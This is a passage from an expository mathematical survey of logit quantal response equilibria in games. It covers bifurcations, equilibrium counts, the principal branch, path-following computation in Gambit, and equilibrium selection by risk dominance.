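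Kianercy and Galstyan use a stag hunt. Hunting stag pays 6 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare pays 3 against a stag hunter and 2 against another hare hunter. Stag's advantage is 5x − 2, so θ = 0.4. The original equilibrium moves toward stag, and the other two equilibria appear at λ ≈ 1.38, with about 18% of players hunting stag.

### The r-Lambert solution and a disputed label

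Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, solve the one-variable equation explicitly, at the price of a less familiar function. The r-Lambert function W_r(z) is defined as the solution y of

$$ye^y+ry=z.$$

With r = 0 this is the ordinary Lambert W function. To bring the equilibrium equation into this form, write it as x + x·exp[−λ(mx − c)] = 1, set k = −λm and r = exp(−λc), and multiply through by kr. The result is

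$$kx\,e^{kx}+r\,kx=kr,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{k}W_r(kr).$$

Evaluating W_r still requires a computer, as solving the original equation does, but mathematicians have already worked out how many values W_r takes. The slope of ye^y + ry is (1 + y)e^y + r, and (1 + y)e^y never falls below −e^(−2). If r is at least e^(−2), which happens whenever λc is at most 2, the function never decreases and there is one solution. For smaller r, the function can take the same value up to three times. Gavin and colleagues work through the cases to count the equilibria in every type of game, assuming a single population whose members meet at random.

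| Type of game | Number of logit equilibria |
|---|---|
| One action is better whatever others do | 1 at every λ |
| Anti-coordination | 1 at every λ |
| Coordination with θ = 1/2 | 1 up to and including λ = 4/m, then 3 |
| Coordination with any other θ | 1 below a critical precision, 2 at it, 3 above it |

In the last row, the critical precision is always above 4/m. When θ is above 1/2, it solves

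$$W_{-1}\left(-e^{1-\lambda c}\right)=1-\frac{\lambda m}{2}-\frac12\sqrt{\lambda m(\lambda m-4)},$$

where W₋₁ is the lower branch of the ordinary Lambert function. This provides an independent check on the worked example. With m = 3 and c = 2, both sides equal −7.20 at λ = 3.113. At the point of tangency kx is one less than this, or −8.20, and dividing by k = −9.34 gives x = 0.878 again.

The change is a pitchfork only when θ = 1/2, although Gavin and colleagues describe it as one in all coordination games. Their own count of equilibria shows this. At a pitchfork, all three equilibria coincide at the critical precision, so the count there is one. A count of two means that the new pair appears at a single point away from the original equilibrium, which is a fold. Kianercy and Galstyan also use the term loosely when they call the typical case a "discontinuous" pitchfork, although they correctly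 identify saddle-nodes (another name for folds) in their analysis of symmetric equilibria.

In the worked example, the new equilibria appear at the other end of the scale from the old one, at a λ more than twice 4/3. Someone expecting a pitchfork would look for them near the old equilibrium, from λ = 4/3 onward.

Gavin and colleagues also noticed in simulations that each equilibrium moves steadily toward its Nash equilibrium as λ grows, but they left the proof for later work. A short proof follows from the formula for λ(x). Except at x = θ, each share x is an equilibrium for at most one value of λ. A branch that turned back would pass through the same share at two values of λ, so no branch can do so.

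### The region with three equilibria, and its cusp

Because only λm and θ matter, one diagram covers every symmetric coordination game. Put λm on the horizontal axis and θ on the vertical axis, and shade the points where there are three equilibria. The line λm(x − θ) touches the log-odds curve when its point of contact is x₋ or x₊, and solving for θ at these two points gives the edges of the shaded region. With w = √(1 − 4/(λm)), they are

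$$\theta=\frac12\pm\left[\frac w2-\frac{1}{\lambda m}\ln\frac{1+w}{1-w}\right].$$

Kianercy and Galstyan derived the same edges with λm and −λc as their axes. For several values of θ, here is the precision at which a game enters the region, and the share choosing A in the equilibrium that appears there:

| Indifference share θ | Critical value of λm | Share choosing A when the pair appears |
|---|---|---|
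| 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 4.42 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 5.49 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 6.89 | 0.82 |
| 0.667 | 9.34 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 19.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 48.6 | 0.98 |

(For θ below 1/2, replace θ by 1 − θ and read the last column as the share choosing B.)

The critical precision rises steeply at the bottom of the table because players' mistakes undermine the equilibrium. If A is worth choosing only when more than 90% of the others choose it, a 10% error rate is enough to make it unattractive. Precision must be high enough to keep errors rare even though A's advantage is small.

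The shaded region is a wedge with its tip at λm = 4 and θ = 1/2. It widens to the right until it covers almost all values of θ between 0 and 1. It never extends outside that range, so games with a dominant action always have a single equilibrium.

Raising the precision moves a given game right along a horizontal line at the height of its θ. The line at θ = 1/2 enters the region with three equilibria through its tip, where the pitchfork occurs. Any other line between 0 and 1 enters through an edge, where a fold occurs. If the payoffs change instead and λm stays fixed above 4, the game moves vertically as θ changes. A pair of equilibria appears when the game enters the region through one edge, and a pair vanishes when it leaves through the other.

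Close to the tip, the region is extremely thin. Expanding the formula for the edges in powers of w shows that its half-width there is approximately

$$\frac{(\lambda m-4)^{3/2}}{24}.$$

Since the power is greater than 1, the two edges have the same direction where they meet, forming a cusp instead of an ordinary corner. At the cusp, even a small change in θ turns the pitchfork into a fold. If θ is 0.51 instead of 0.50, the critical precision rises by about 10%. By then the original equilibrium has fallen to 21% choosing A, and the new pair appears at 65%. Payoffs that balance exactly are easy to arrange in a laboratory but would be a coincidence elsewhere, so we should expect folds in symmetric coordination games outside the laboratory.

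The cusp is a standard shape in catastrophe theory, which classifies how smooth changes in a system's parameters can produce sudden changes in its equilibria. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, review that theory and its links to quantal response equilibrium. They draw the solutions of the textbook example, x³ = u₁x + u₂, as a folded surface and show a pitchfork and two folds as slices of the surface. The equation has one solution or three, depending on u₁ and u₂.

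The logit equation reduces to this form near the tip. Let y = x − 1/2 and replace the log odds of x by the first two terms of its series, 4y + 16y³/3. Then

$$\frac{16}{3}y^3=(\lambda m-4)\,y+\lambda m\left(\tfrac12-\theta\right).$$

The first parameter measures how far the precision is above 4/m, and the second measures how far the payoffs are from balance. The cubic is accurate only near the tip. At θ = 2/3, the approximate half-width formula above gives a critical value of λm of about 6.5, but the true value is 9.34.

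### Anti-coordination: one population or two roles

In an anti-coordination game, each player wants to choose the action the other does not. The simplest version pays 1 for mismatching and 0 for matching. If the other player chooses A with probability x, A's advantage is (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x, so m = −2.

Suppose first that the players come from one large population, meet at random and cannot tell who should take which action. A single choice probability x then describes everyone. The line in the diagram slopes down and the log-odds curve slopes up, so they cross once at every λ, and in this game they cross at x = 1/2.

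Now give the two players distinct roles, say Row and Column, and let Row choose A with probability x and Column with probability y. Zhang writes the equilibrium conditions as

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp[\lambda(2y-1)]},\qquad y=\frac{1}{1+\exp[\lambda(2x-1)]}.$$

An even split solves both equations at every λ. Above λ = 2, two more solutions exist, in which one role mostly chooses A and the other mostly chooses B. In these two solutions at λ = 3, one role chooses A 93% of the time and the other 7%.

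We can see where the 2 comes from by swapping the names of Column's two actions and leaving Row's alone. Mismatching then becomes matching, and the game becomes a coordination game with a payoff slope of 2 and θ = 1/2, so its pitchfork is at λ = 4/2 = 2. This relabelling is impossible in a single population, because everyone has to use the same labels.

The feedback also works differently. In one population, a rise in x makes A less attractive to everyone, which pushes x back down. With two roles, a rise in Row's x makes Column choose A less often, and this makes A more attractive to Row. Two dampening steps in a row reinforce each other. Kianercy and Galstyan's general tangency condition for two players covers this case. When the players have the same payoff slope and the same precision, it reads

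$$\lambda^2m^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)=1,$$

in which the sign of m has disappeared. Since x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4, it requires λ|m| to be at least 4. If the two slopes have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, their product replaces m² and is negative, so the condition can never hold.

This is why the two drivers in the previous section could have additional equilibria while the large population of commuters could not.

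Here the pitchfork remains even when θ moves away from 1/2. Kianercy and Galstyan's example is a version of Hawk–Dove in which a hawk gets −3 against a hawk and 1 against a dove, while a dove gets −1 against a hawk and 0 against a dove. If the opponent plays hawk with probability x, hawk's advantage over dove is 1 − 3x, so θ = 1/3. The pitchfork occurs where both players have the same x and it satisfies both the equilibrium equation and 3λx(1 − x) = 1. This happens at λ ≈ 1.37, where each plays hawk 42% of the time. At λ = 2, the game has one equilibrium in which both play hawk 40% of the time and two in which one plays it 85% of the time and the other 4%.

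A pitchfork needs a symmetry, which can be between the actions or between the players. In a coordination game the two outer equilibria favour different actions, so they are mirror images only if the payoffs treat A and B alike. In Hawk–Dove they favour different players, and exchanging the players turns one into the other whatever θ is. The version of Chicken that Harré and colleagues analyse is even more lopsided. Both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight; otherwise the one who goes straight gets 1 and the one who swerves gets −1, so θ is only 0.1. If both drivers choose with equal precision, there is still a pitchfork, at λ ≈ 0.49, where each goes straight 29% of the time.

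## Unequal players and more actions: equilibria that appear and disappear

In most games the two players have different payoffs. Suppose Row chooses the first of two actions with probability x, and Column does so with probability y. Row's payoff advantage from the first action is Ay + a, and Column's is Bx + b. The slopes A and B measure how much each player's advantage depends on the other's choice. The equilibrium conditions are

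$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\lambda(Ay+a),\qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\lambda(Bx+b).$$

To find where the number of solutions changes, follow a small change in x around the loop. If x rises by dx, Column's response changes by λB·y(1 − y)dx. Row's response to that change is λA·x(1 − x) times as large. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original change by the product of the two factors. The curve that takes x to Row's response to Column's response touches the diagonal where this product equals 1:

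$$\lambda^2AB\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)=1.$$

With equal slopes, this is the condition from the end of the previous section. If the players have separate precisions, their product replaces λ². The condition can hold only if λ²AB is at least 16, so there is a single equilibrium for every λ below 4/√(AB). Matching pennies never meets the condition because its slopes have opposite signs (in the Ochs game, A is 1.39 and B is −2.23).

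When A and B have the same sign, there can be up to three equilibria but never more. A calculation by Kianercy and Galstyan shows why. Let u be Row's log odds of choosing the first action, and v Column's log odds in response. As u rises, the logarithm of the product above changes at a rate proportional to

$$-\Big[2\sinh u+\lambda B\tanh\frac v2\Big].$$

Both terms in the bracket increase with u, so the bracket changes sign only once. The product rises to a single peak and then falls, so it equals 1 at most twice and the curve crosses the diagonal at most three times.

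### Three logit equilibria around one Nash equilibrium

In the coordination games of the previous section, extra equilibria appeared at some precision and then stayed. In other games, they can vanish again as precision increases. Let Row's advantage from the first action be y + 0.1, and Column's 20(x − 0.8). Row's first action is dominant because its advantage is positive whatever Column does. Column prefers the first action only if Row chooses it more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to choose their first action.

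At λ = 3, the game has three logit equilibria. If Column almost never chooses the first action, Row's advantage from choosing it is about 0.1, and Row does so 57% of the time. This is well below 80%, so Column has good reason to stay with the second action. If Column almost always chooses the first action, Row's advantage is about 1.1, and Row chooses the first action 96% of the time, which is enough to keep Column choosing it too. The third equilibrium lies between these two.

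The following table lists points along the whole curve of equilibria, in order, starting from uniform play.

| λ | Row's probability x | Column's probability y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.000 |
| 12.09 (fold) | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.783 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.639 |
| 1.81 (fold) | 0.850 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.979 |
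| 3 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Row's probability rises all the way down the table, while λ rises to 12.09, falls to 1.81 and then rises again. Plotted against λ, Row's probability therefore forms an S-shaped curve. There is one equilibrium when λ is below 1.81, three when it is between 1.81 and 12.09, and one when it is above 12.09. So the number of equilibria can fall as players become more precise.

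The window closes at high precision because Row eventually responds strongly even to an advantage of 0.1. Kianercy and Galstyan give formulas for the window's ends when Column makes no errors. Row's log odds must reach ln 4 for a probability of 80%. An advantage of 1.1 is enough once λ exceeds ln 4/1.1, or 1.26, and an advantage of 0.1 is enough once λ exceeds ln 4/0.1, or 13.9. Column's errors narrow this window to the one in the table. Yang and colleagues prove a result implying that, once Row's precision exceeds 13.9, Column cannot mostly choose the second action in any equilibrium, whatever Column's precision.

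Column's 80% threshold also matters. Row always chooses the first action more than half the time. If Column's threshold were below 50%, Column would also choose it more than half the time in every equilibrium. Both response curves flatten out in that region, so they could cross there only once. Extra equilibria therefore require Column to choose the first action less than half the time when Row plays uniformly.

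The example also contradicts Kianercy and Galstyan's conclusion that windows of this kind cannot occur when the players have equal precisions. They found such windows when the precisions differed, with the same payoff ratios as here, but multiplying Column's payoffs by 20 has the same effect as making Column 20 times as precise. They reduce the question to a quadratic equation in 1/λ and look for a positive root by requiring its first and last coefficients to have opposite signs, but a quadratic can also have two positive roots when those signs agree.

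### A prisoner's dilemma with two pitchforks

Equilibria can also appear and disappear when the players have equal stakes. Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, find multiple logit equilibria in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. One pitchfork opens a loop and a second, facing the other way, closes it, a pattern they call a "pleated loop". They also prove that two-player, two-action games have no bifurcations more complicated than folds and cusps.

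Suppose, for example, that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4.05 and a lone cooperator gets 0.95. Defecting then gives a player 1.05 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, but only 0.05 more if the other player defects. If the other player defects with probability y, the expected advantage of defecting is 1.05 − y.

At low precision both players defect equally often. As in Hawk–Dove, each player's reason to defect weakens when the other defects more, so a pitchfork can drive them apart. To locate the pitchforks, set x = y in the equilibrium conditions and in the bifurcation condition, and then eliminate λ:

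$$x+x(1-x)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=1.05.$$

This equation has two solutions, x = 0.826 at a precision of λ = 6.96 and x = 0.983 at λ = 61.3. There are three equilibria between those precisions. At λ = 20, for example, both players can defect 92% of the time, or either player can defect 74% of the time while the other defects 99.8% of the time. Above λ = 61.3, even an advantage of 0.05 makes both players defect almost always.

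The left side of the equation never exceeds about 1.10, so there is no such window if the 1.05 in the advantage is replaced by a number above that maximum. The effect therefore requires the advantage of defection to be much smaller against defectors than against cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kianercy and Galstyan study, the advantage is 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, and there is only one logit equilibrium at every precision.

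If the two players differ slightly, the pitchforks break up and some equilibria form a closed loop separate from the main curve, which starts at uniform play. Let Row's advantage from defection be 1.05 − y and Column's 1.06 − x. No equilibrium at positive λ can have x = y, because the advantages would then differ and so would the responses. At low precision Column defects slightly more than Row, so the main curve never crosses to the side where Row defects more. Yet at λ = 20 there is an equilibrium in which Row defects 99.5% of the time and Column 79%. It lies on the closed loop, which appears at one fold and disappears at another, so a search that only follows the main curve would miss it.

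### The condition for any finite game

For games with more players or actions, write the equilibrium condition as x − F(x, λ) = 0, where F gives everyone's logit response to the profile x. Since each player's probabilities sum to 1, leave out one probability per player. Let J be the Jacobian of this system,

$$J=I-\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

If J is invertible at an equilibrium, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a small change in λ moves that equilibrium slightly and creates no others next to it. Nor can an equilibrium enter or leave through the edge of the set of profiles, because the logit rule gives every action positive probability. The number of equilibria can therefore change only at a precision where some equilibrium satisfies

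$$\det J=0.$$

With two players and two actions, the off-diagonal entries of J are −λA·x(1 − x) and −λB·y(1 − y). Setting the determinant to zero gives the condition at the start of this section. *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) gives the general condition in a similar form, as a loop between one player's response and everyone else's.

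They are right to say only that a bifurcation *may* occur there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the two pitchforks meet when the 1.05 is raised to about 1.10. The determinant then reaches zero at a single precision, but the game has one equilibrium before, at and after it.

### Why the number is usually odd

The sign of det J also explains why the counts so far have usually been 1 or 3. An equilibrium has index +1 if det J is positive and −1 if it is negative. At a fold, the two equilibria that appear or vanish have opposite indices, so the sum does not change. At λ = 0 the responses don't depend on x, so J is the identity matrix and the single equilibrium has index +1. The sum therefore stays at 1 as λ grows. If n equilibria have index −1, then n + 1 have index +1, and the total is 2n + 1, which is odd.

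In the first example, at λ = 3, the product λ²AB·x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) is about 6.7 at the middle equilibrium and below 0.001 at the outer two. The determinant is 1 minus this product, so the index is −1 at the middle equilibrium and +1 at the outer two.

The rule has exceptions at isolated precisions, such as at a fold, where the new pair of equilibria is still a single point. In some special games, it can also fail over a range of precisions. But Zhang proves that for almost all games the equilibria form smooth curves over λ that do not cross or branch. One curve leads from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium. Any other curve is either a closed loop or has both ends at infinite precision. Except at folds, the first curve contributes an odd number of equilibria at any given λ, and each of the others contributes an even number.

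Harré and colleagues explain that a nondegenerate two-player game likewise has an odd number of Nash equilibria. The proof also uses paths. Each path has two ends, and every end is a Nash equilibrium except one artificial starting point.

### A coordination game with three actions

With three actions, a game can have well over three equilibria. Suppose two players each get 3 if both choose action 1, 2 if both choose action 2, 1 if both choose action 3, and nothing if they choose differently. Both players must use the same strategy in equilibrium. If their strategies differed, the left side of the monotonicity equation from the section on low precision would be positive and the right side negative.

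Write a_i for the payoff from matching on action i. The logit rule makes p_i proportional to exp(λa_i p_i). Setting t_i = λa_i p_i turns the equilibrium condition into

$$t_ie^{-t_i}=a_is,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t_1}{3}+\frac{t_2}{2}+t_3,$$

where s is the same number for all three actions. The second equation says that the probabilities sum to 1. As t grows, te^(−t) rises until t = 1 and then falls, so for each s an action has a low value of t and a high one. Choosing high or low for each action and varying s produces every equilibrium.

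The largest possible s is 1/(3e), where action 1's low and high values meet. The curves with t₁ low therefore join those with t₁ high, and there are four curves in all, one for each choice of high or low for actions 2 and 3. With both low, the curve starts at uniform play and λ rises steadily along it. On each of the other three, λ comes down from infinity to a minimum and goes back up, which gives a fold:

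| λ at the fold | Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 at the fold | Nash equilibria that the new pair approaches | Equilibria above the fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0.15, 0.76, 0.09 | all on 2; mixture of 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3.76 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.89 | all on 3; mixture of 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 4.70 | 0.06, 0.23, 0.70 | mixture of 2 and 3; mixture of all three | 7 |

Every fold here pairs two equilibria that use action 1. The first fold occurs at a somewhat higher λ than it would without action 3, because action 3 attracts some mistaken choices, which makes coordinating on action 2 less rewarding. With only actions 1 and 2, the payoff slope is 5 and players are indifferent when 40% choose action 1, so by the table in the previous section the extra pair appears at λ = 6.89/5 ≈ 1.38.

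If all three matching payoffs are 1 instead, the folds happen together by symmetry. The game has one equilibrium up to λ = 2.746, where three pairs appear, each favouring a different action with a probability of about 58%. Above that it has seven equilibria, except at λ = 3, where one member of each pair passes through uniform play, leaving four. The three that pass through it favour one action over the other two before λ = 3, and two actions over the third afterwards. The first new equilibria therefore appear well away from uniform play, unlike in the two-action game with equal payoffs. More generally, pure coordination on n actions gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria at high precision, one for each non-empty set of actions.

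The progression 1, 3, 5, 7 comes from the simple payoffs, and other three-action games do not follow it. *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (2012) uses a three-strategy game to show that equilibria can appear and disappear at folds as precision changes. So with three or more actions, neither the number of logit equilibria at one precision nor the number of Nash equilibria determines how many logit equilibria there are at a higher precision.

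### Other response functions

Some of these results would hold for any smooth noisy response, and others need the logit rule. Zhang's examples help to separate them. In one, a player chooses the first action with probability 1/2 plus λ times its advantage, capped at 0 and 1. Row's advantage is y − 2/3 and Column's is x − 1/3, as in the "battle of the sexes", where both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Away from the caps, the conditions are

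$$x=\tfrac12+\lambda\left(y-\tfrac23\right),\qquad y=\tfrac12+\lambda\left(x-\tfrac13\right).$$

Below λ = 1 these two lines cross once. At λ = 1 both reduce to y = x + 1/6, so every point on that line from (0, 1/6) to (5/6, 1) is an equilibrium. (Zhang says that every profile is an equilibrium, but x = y = 1/2 is not, because Row's response to y = 1/2 is 1/3.) Above λ = 1 there are three equilibria. At λ = 1.2 they are (0, 0.1), (0.41, 0.59) and (0.9, 1), and the outer two reach the corners at λ = 1.5.

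The logit rule produces no such continuum in this game, because its response curves bend and cannot lie on top of each other. Instead, an ordinary pitchfork occurs at λ ≈ 4.12, where Row chooses the first action 42% of the time and Column 58%. It arises from a symmetry that swaps the players and relabels their actions at the same time. Kianercy and Galstyan found that a coordination game has this kind of pitchfork when the players have equal slopes and their indifference probabilities sum to 1, as 1/3 and 2/3 do.

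The maximum of three equilibria in two-action games also depends on the shape of the response function. A smooth curve with several steep steps could cross the diagonal many times, and Zhang notes that some response functions give infinitely many separate equilibria. Uniqueness at low precision requires a bounded slope, which the square-root response in the previous section lacked.

If the response jumps, an equilibrium may not even exist. Zhang considers players who choose at random when λ times the payoff difference is between −1 and 1, and otherwise always take the better action. In a zero-sum game where Row's advantage is 2 − 3y and Column's is 3x − 2, random play is an equilibrium below λ = 2. From λ = 2 onward, there is no equilibrium, because the half-point advantages at x = y = 1/2 are large enough that both players stop randomizing, and at every pure profile one player would switch.

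For almost all games, the odd-number rule does not depend on the logit formula. Extra equilibria come in pairs under any response function that is twice continuously differentiable, favours better actions and approaches exact best response as λ grows, because Zhang's theorem about smooth curves covers all such functions.

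## The principal branch and the Nash equilibrium it reaches

In every game, one curve of logit equilibria, called the principal branch, starts at uniform play when λ is 0. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games this branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium, as λ goes to infinity. For example, in the coordination game where A pays 4 or 0 and B pays 3 or 2, the share choosing A goes from 50% down to 0% along the branch, so everyone chooses B in the limit. The theorem therefore also provides a theory of equilibrium selection, a rule that picks one Nash equilibrium when a game has several.

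"Almost all" here means that if one drew the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

### Why the branch leads to one Nash equilibrium

The proof starts by counting equations. If N probabilities remain after leaving out one per player, as before, the equilibrium condition F(x, λ) − x = 0 consists of N equations in N + 1 unknowns, the probabilities and λ. With one more unknown than equations, the solutions should form curves, just as one equation in two unknowns usually describes a curve in the plane.

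This can fail at special points. The equation x² − y² = 0 describes two lines that cross at the origin, where both partial derivatives of x² − y² are zero. To exclude such crossings, the N × (N + 1) matrix of derivatives must have rank N at every equilibrium.

Zhang uses the transversality theorem to show this for almost all games. By that theorem, if the matrix has rank N when the payoffs can vary along with x and λ, then for almost every fixed set of payoffs it also has rank N when only x and λ vary. The logit rule meets this condition. When λ is positive, raising all of a player's payoffs from one action shifts that player's response toward the action without changing the other players' responses. Combinations of such changes can move the responses in any direction. At λ = 0 the responses are constant, so the derivative with respect to x is minus the identity matrix, which already has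 rank N.

In almost all games, the equilibria form smooth curves that never cross or fork. The curve that starts at uniform play cannot return to λ = 0, where uniform play is the only equilibrium, or leave through the edge of the set of profiles. It also cannot stay within a bounded range of λ forever, because it would then have to return repeatedly to the neighbourhood of some equilibrium, where the solutions form only one short arc. The curve must therefore go to infinite λ, where its limit points are Nash equilibria. Almost all games have finitely many Nash equilibria, and a continuous curve cannot keep moving between isolated points, so it converges to one of them.

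Zhang also has the weaker result that in every game, some connected set of equilibria links uniform play to at least one Nash equilibrium, but this set may fork in the exceptional games.

### Symmetric games as exceptions

Symmetric games are exceptional in this sense, since a randomly drawn game has probability zero of being symmetric. The theorem does not cover them, and its conclusion is false for some of them. In the game where each player gets 1 for mismatching and 0 for matching, the principal branch forks at λ = 2, and following it from uniform play can lead to any of the game's three Nash equilibria. Zhang shows that the same thing happens in every symmetric two-action anti-coordination game, a class that makes up a quarter of all symmetric two-action games.

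His remedy is to consider only profiles in which everyone uses the same strategy. Within that smaller set, the theorem holds for almost all symmetric games, and the limit in an anti-coordination game is the mixed equilibrium. That prediction makes sense for a single population without roles but is fragile for two identifiable players. Zhang also proves that in almost all two-player, two-action coordination games the principal branch ends at a pure equilibrium. Relabelling one player's actions turns an anti-coordination game into a coordination game, so even a tiny difference between the two players' payoffs normally makes the branch end at a pure equilibrium there too.

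### Turning points

The principal branch is a smooth curve, but λ need not rise all the way along it. In the example from the previous section where Row's advantage is y + 0.1 and Column's is 20(x − 0.8), λ rises to 12.09, falls to 1.81, and then rises again. The two points where it changes direction are folds. A principal branch normally has an even number of folds because λ rises at the start and must eventually go to infinity. Zhang states that the number is always finite for the logit rule and credits the result to Turocy.

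In that example, all three equilibria at λ = 3 lie on the principal branch, so the branch does not give a single prediction there. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, describe the principal branch as giving a unique equilibrium for each λ in almost every game. That claim is too strong, because folds in the branch survive small changes in the payoffs, so the games that have them do not have probability zero.

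### Following the branch by computer

Raising λ in small steps and solving the equilibrium equations each time, starting from the previous solution, traces the branch only up to a turning point. In the example, there is no equilibrium near the previous one just above λ = 12.09, so the solver either fails or jumps to a distant solution.

Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) presents a method that avoids this problem by measuring progress by arc length, the distance travelled along the curve when λ is treated as an additional coordinate. This allows λ to rise or fall along the curve.

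Each step consists of a predictor and a corrector. The predictor finds the tangent to the curve by solving the linear equations that keep the equilibrium conditions satisfied to first order, then moves a short distance along it. Because the curve bends, the new point is slightly off the curve, and the corrector uses Newton's method to bring it back. A common version makes the smallest change to x and λ that solves the linearised equations, and repeats until the error is negligible.

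The coordination game with advantage 3x − 2 has only one equation, so a step is easy to do by hand. Write the equilibrium condition as

$$H(x,\lambda)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}-\lambda(3x-2)=0.$$

At the starting point, x = 0.5 and λ = 0, the derivatives of H are 4 with respect to x and 0.5 with respect to λ, so x falls by 0.125 along the tangent for each unit rise in λ. A step of length 0.5 along the tangent leads to x = 0.438 and λ = 0.496, where H is 0.091 instead of 0. One Newton correction gives x = 0.405 and λ = 0.487, where H is −0.002. A second gives x = 0.406 and λ = 0.488, which is on the curve to three decimals. The next step starts there, with a new tangent that points in the same general direction as the last.

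At a turning point, the tangent has no λ component. The matrix of derivatives with respect to x alone is singular there, but the matrix that also includes the derivatives with respect to λ still has full rank, by the theorem above. The algorithm therefore follows the curve through the turning point without special treatment.

Gambit, a free software package for game theory, implements the method in its gambit-logit program. The program starts with steps of length 0.03, then lengthens them when Newton's method converges quickly and shortens them when it converges slowly, changing the length by at most 10% at a time. In the documentation's sample run, the first values of λ are 0, 0.023 and 0.048, and by the end λ is growing by exactly 10% per step as it passes one million. The program stops when no player could gain more than a set fraction of the range of payoffs by deviating (10⁻⁸ by default).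 Researchers can also estimate λ by searching along the path for the value that best fits a set of data, as Bland and Turocy do.

The program traces only the principal branch. In the coordination game above, it follows x down to 0 and misses the pair of equilibria that appears at λ = 3.113 with 88% choosing A, and nothing in its output shows that they exist. The method can trace any branch if given a starting point. For a branch whose ends are at infinite precision, one can start near a known Nash equilibrium at a high λ and work downward. A closed loop, like the one in the lopsided prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, has no ends, so even a complete list of the Nash equilibria would not provide a starting point.

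### Games with several stages

McKelvey and Palfrey extended the logit model in 1998 to extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence, by treating each decision point as if a separate agent chose there by the logit rule. Turocy's *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) adapts the path-following algorithm to this extension. The limits as λ grows without bound are sequential equilibria, in which every choice, even at points that play never reaches, is optimal given beliefs consistent with very small mistakes. The algorithm works with logarithms of probabilities, because the probability of a bad action shrinks exponentially in λ and soon becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

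A multi-stage game can have a different limit if each player instead chooses a complete plan in advance. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, apply the logit model to a small public goods game with punishment. In Zhang's numerical version, player 1 decides whether to pay 1 to benefit player 2, who can then pay 1 to fine player 1 for giving nothing. With a fine of 5, the principal branch ends with player 1 always giving and player 2 planning to punish half the time.

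Planning to punish is never better for player 2 than planning not to, and it is worse whenever player 1 gives nothing. But as λ grows, the probability that player 1 gives nothing falls so fast that λ times the expected loss from planning to punish goes to zero, and player 2 remains indifferent. In the agent version, player 2 decides after seeing that player 1 gave nothing. Punishing then lowers player 2's payoff by 1 for certain, so the probability of punishing goes to zero as λ grows, and player 1 stops giving.

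For the plan-ahead branch to end in giving, the fine must also be large enough. The approximate formula in Zhang's thesis implies a threshold of 4, but solving the exact condition gives about 4.12. With a fine of exactly 4, player 1 gives about 70% of the time when λ is between 1.5 and 2, but the probability of giving falls to zero as λ goes to infinity.

The limit with a fine of 5 is not normal-form perfect. The strategies in a normal-form perfect equilibrium remain optimal against some sequence of ever smaller mistakes, and the plan to punish does not. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, compute a variant of the logit model whose limits are always normal-form perfect. Each player evaluates payoffs as if the others made small additional mistakes, whose size is proportional to a parameter t that goes to zero.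 Precision grows much faster than the mistakes shrink, roughly like exp(1/t), so λ times the payoff lost by choosing a bad plan still goes to infinity.

The number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points. Hou and colleagues also address this problem by using the sequence form, which assigns probabilities to sequences of a player's own actions and grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree.

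A similar theorem holds for finite discounted stochastic games, in which play moves among a finite set of states and future payoffs count for less. A branch of logit equilibria leads from uniform play to a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which actions depend only on the current state and are optimal in every state.

### Risk dominance and unequal stakes

Two-player, two-action coordination games offer the simplest test of which Nash equilibrium the branch reaches, because Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance already selects one. Let x be the probability that Row chooses the first action and y the probability that Column does. After removing irrelevant constants, Zhang writes any such game as follows.

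| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 − q, c(1 − p) | 0, 0 |
| **Second** | 0, 0 | q, cp |

Row prefers the first action when y is above q, and Column prefers it when x is above p. The ratio of Column's payoff slope to Row's is c.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating. This product is (1 − q)·c(1 − p) at (1, 1), where both choose the first action, and q·cp at (0, 0), where both choose the second. The stakes c cancel in the comparison, so (1, 1) is risk dominant when p + q < 1.

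Turocy's 2005 paper stated that the principal branch converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium in 2×2 games. Zhang found an error in the proof, which relied on the assumption that p and q are on the same side of one half, so that the same equilibrium is favoured for each player separately. Under that assumption, the branch does reach the risk-dominant equilibrium for any c. But p + q can be below 1 even when either p or q is above one half, and then the equilibrium the branch reaches depends on c.

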